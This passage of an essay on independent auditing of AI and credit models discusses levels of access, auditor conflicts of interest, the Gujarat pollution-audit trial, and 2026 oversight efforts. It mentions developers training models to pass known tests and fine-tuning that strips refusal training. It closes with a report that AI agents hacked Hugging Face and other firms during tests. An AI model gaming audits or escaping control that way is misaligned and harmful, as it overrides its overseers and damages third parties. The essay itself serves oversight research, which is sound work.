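Auditors can be right about what they examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer usually runs many versions of a model, and the one with the fewest safeguards may be an internal tool that outsiders never see. A small change to a filter can also make last month's findings out of date. At the applicant's bank, an auditor might approve the main credit model while one branch still uses its predecessor, or approve the main model in March, before the bank changes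 its risk limit in April. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and to state when a finding stops being valid.

### What auditors can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. An auditor of the bank's model could use them like this:

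| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's output for any input | Submit pairs of loan files that differ only in age |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Notice that age pushed an applicant close to the limit without crossing it |
| White-box | All the model's numbers and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | Search systematically for files that the model gets badly wrong |
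| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results | Discover that the training data included hardly any recent movers |

Brundage and colleagues add interviews with staff, who can describe how the company makes decisions in practice. An engineer might mention that a manager cut a test short, which no document would record.

Auditors who can see only a model's outputs can find faults but can't prove there are none, because nobody can try every input. A developer who knows which tests are coming can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

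White-box access makes the search for faults much more efficient. Auditors can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, then follow the changes that push the model towards a failure. They can also retrain the model slightly to see what it could do for someone who stole it. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have almost entirely undone this training by retraining them on a small number of harmful examples.

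Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with access to the internals can also test whether a second program can tell conservative users from liberal ones by the chatbot's internal activity. If it can't, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to their politics. This evidence depends on the quality of the second program, since a better one might find a signal it missed.

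Auditors still need to test the system by querying it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they need at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system they are auditing. Code and documents may describe a version that the company has since changed. An auditor could look for faults in the internals and then query the live service to check whether it has them too.

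Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their programs on the company's own servers, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues also point out that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

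In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had mostly worked with outputs alone. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user. They propose four levels of assurance, so that people can tell how much an audit proves:

| Level | Typical length | Access | State of readiness in January 2026 |
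|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions, plus limited internal information | A few early pilots |
| 2 | Months | Partial access to internals, decision records and staff in several departments | Expected during 2026 |
| 3 | Years | Full access to internals, and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

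The first two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. A company that advertises an "independent audit" at level 1 has therefore given very little evidence that it is telling the truth.

### When the audited company pays

The company normally chooses and pays its auditor. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, since a strict one may lose the next contract to a less strict competitor.

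Brundage and colleagues cite the scandals at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are so few frontier AI developers that almost any specialist auditor would also depend on a few clients. Each developer also has power over auditors because it decides who may see its unpublished information. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know these pressures well, though they also stand to gain if audits become common.

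The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied a scheme that had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Plants hired and paid their own auditors. The rules already included many of the usual safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

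Together with the state regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
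4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulate matter, Duflo and colleagues report in a summary that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reforms didn't work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

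Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest measures for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

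The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and repeat checks alone would achieve little if a reputation for leniency still won customers.

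The colleges that checked the auditors could also have cheated, though they had less reason to. They weren't allowed to audit these plants, so they weren't competing for the plants' business. But mostly the same colleges took the final pollution measurements, so the finding that pollution fell also depends on their honesty. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

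Regulators could easily copy the central fund for AI by charging every developer, or every large bank, a fee. Random assignment would be harder because it needs many qualified auditors, and frontier AI has few. Repeat checks would work for some questions. A second auditor could rerun a test on the same version of a model, or recalculate a credit model's error rate among recent movers. But two competent, honest auditors may disagree about whether a company takes safety seriously enough, and a bonus for agreement would then reward them for guessing each other's opinion.

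Planted faults might work better for such judgements. Duflo and colleagues cite David Rahman's theoretical paper *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have a developer disable a safeguard on a test copy of its model, then see whether the auditors notice.

### Audits as rituals

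Some companies want audits because they hope to gain the public's trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the lectures *A Question of Trust* in 2002, has long argued that the aim should be to help people trust only those who are trustworthy, rather than to increase trust. For that, people need evidence of who is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. By this standard, the Gujarat reforms succeeded partly because they led auditors to report worse results for many plants.

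In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how audits can become what he called rituals of verification. Auditing had spread rapidly through British public services in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors often couldn't judge the work itself, such as teaching or medical care, so they checked whether the organisation had procedures for controlling it and kept the right records. Organisations then put their effort into producing records that auditors could check. An audit could therefore reassure people without anyone having found out whether the work was good.

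Gujarat's old system fits this description. Plants submitted reports, and the regulator barely reviewed them because it didn't believe them.

Power's argument also applies to some of the proposed remedies. Auditors who examine a whole company have to read its policies, risk assessments and records of decisions, which the company can write to please them. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by having auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and ask staff how closely practice follows policy. They also expect companies to fix many faults before the auditor publishes. That is good for safety, but it means even a strict auditor may publish mostly favourable reports. If auditors listed the faults companies had fixed, readers could tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

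### Checkers who can expose each other

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body would probably help, but if the industry came to control it, nobody below it could correct it.

In the late 1990s, the criminologist John Braithwaite suggested arranging guardians in a circle instead of a hierarchy, so that each can hold the others to account. This may sound like the examiners who all certify one another, but the members have different incentives. Experts who vouch for each other all benefit if nobody looks closely. In a well-designed circle, somebody benefits from exposing each member's mistakes and has separate evidence of them. For the applicant's bank, the circle might look like this:

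| Who checks | What they can find out | Why they might stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Whether the model does what the bank claims | They want the next contract |
| Courts | What is in documents that the bank would rather withhold | They act only if someone sues |
| Journalists | Patterns across many customers, and what staff say in private | They need sources and a story people will read |
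| Rival lenders and auditors | Whether a claim is too good to be true | They may have the same faults |
| Affected people | Mistakes about themselves | They rarely know how the bank treated others |

Wirecard's collapse shows that such a circle can work, but slowly. The company's auditor approved its accounts for years. The *Financial Times* began questioning them in 2015, and in 2019 the German financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The newspaper kept publishing. A second accounting firm then could not verify much of the company's business, and in June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist. The auditor and the regulator had both failed, and a newspaper with no legal powers over the company had started the correction.

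With a circle like this, the applicant needs some reason to think that somebody would probably have exposed a false audit by now, but she doesn't need to find one guardian who deserves complete trust. She can reasonably think so about a large bank under constant scrutiny. If nobody has looked at a small local lender, though, the lack of reported problems is little evidence that its audit is right.

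The checkers' silence is also weaker evidence that an audit is sound if they all depend on the same company. Suppose five checkers each have a 30% chance of exposing a false audit. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they all rely on the company's records, and there is a 40% chance that the company has doctored these well enough to fool everyone, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.6 × 83%, or about 50%.

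| Who is checking | Chance that someone exposes the false audit |
|---|---|
| Five checkers with independent evidence | 83% |
| Five who all use the company's records | 50% |
| Ten who all use the company's records | 58% |
| Five who use the company's records, plus one insider | 65% |

The insider in the last row also has a 30% chance of exposing the audit, but already knows whether the records are genuine. Adding the insider raises the overall chance of exposure more than adding five checkers does. No matter how many people studied the company's records, their combined chance of exposing the audit could never exceed 60%.

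Frontier AI is uncomfortably close to the dependent case. Evaluators need developers' permission to test unreleased models and sometimes take their money. Courts need expert witnesses and journalists need sources, but many of the people who understand these models best work for the developers or may want to. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction.

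Rivals are less dependent on the company they assess. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's models, and each has the skill and a motive to find the other's faults. But neither has much reason to publicise a fault they share, because doing so could lead to strict rules for both.

### Outside checks on AI in 2026

In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed seven weeks later, is weaker. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the French safety group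 CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

Developers promised to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". The second condition may matter more, because existing practice gives most evaluators very little access. The declaration doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, so an evaluator whom a developer turns away has nowhere to appeal. Elsewhere, the signatories commit more firmly to independent evaluation under the oversight of national authorities, but they set no penalties.

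Two other promises would do more for mutual checking. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare them. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, who can supply evidence that the company hasn't selected.

The American arrangements are the hardest for outsiders to judge. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not give details. The testers may be excellent, and they have good reason to keep some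 tests secret, such as tests of whether a model helps with weapons. But journalists and rivals can't catch a tester's mistakes if they don't know what the tester is supposed to do. The government could say who does the testing and how often models fail without revealing dangerous details.

The European Commission has the strongest powers, because it doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. It has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself since 2 August, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. It can appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code, according to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft detailed rules also mentioned model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model.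 Casper and colleagues would call that white-box access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can evaluate a model when the information it requested is insufficient or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, and can fine companies that refuse access.

The developer doesn't choose these experts, which removes one of the conflicts that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. The Commission still has to find people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that build them. The power covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission could use it to inspect a language model that the applicant's bank rents, but not the bank's own small credit model.

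The powers may soon face their first serious test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December, after the companies' AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, and that some argue its research exemption covers the tests in which the hacks happened. Reuters noted in December, in its account of a Bloomberg report, that both companies had themselves disclosed the agents' escapes. The investigations would test whether the Commission can punish a known failure, but not whether it could discover one that a company had hidden.
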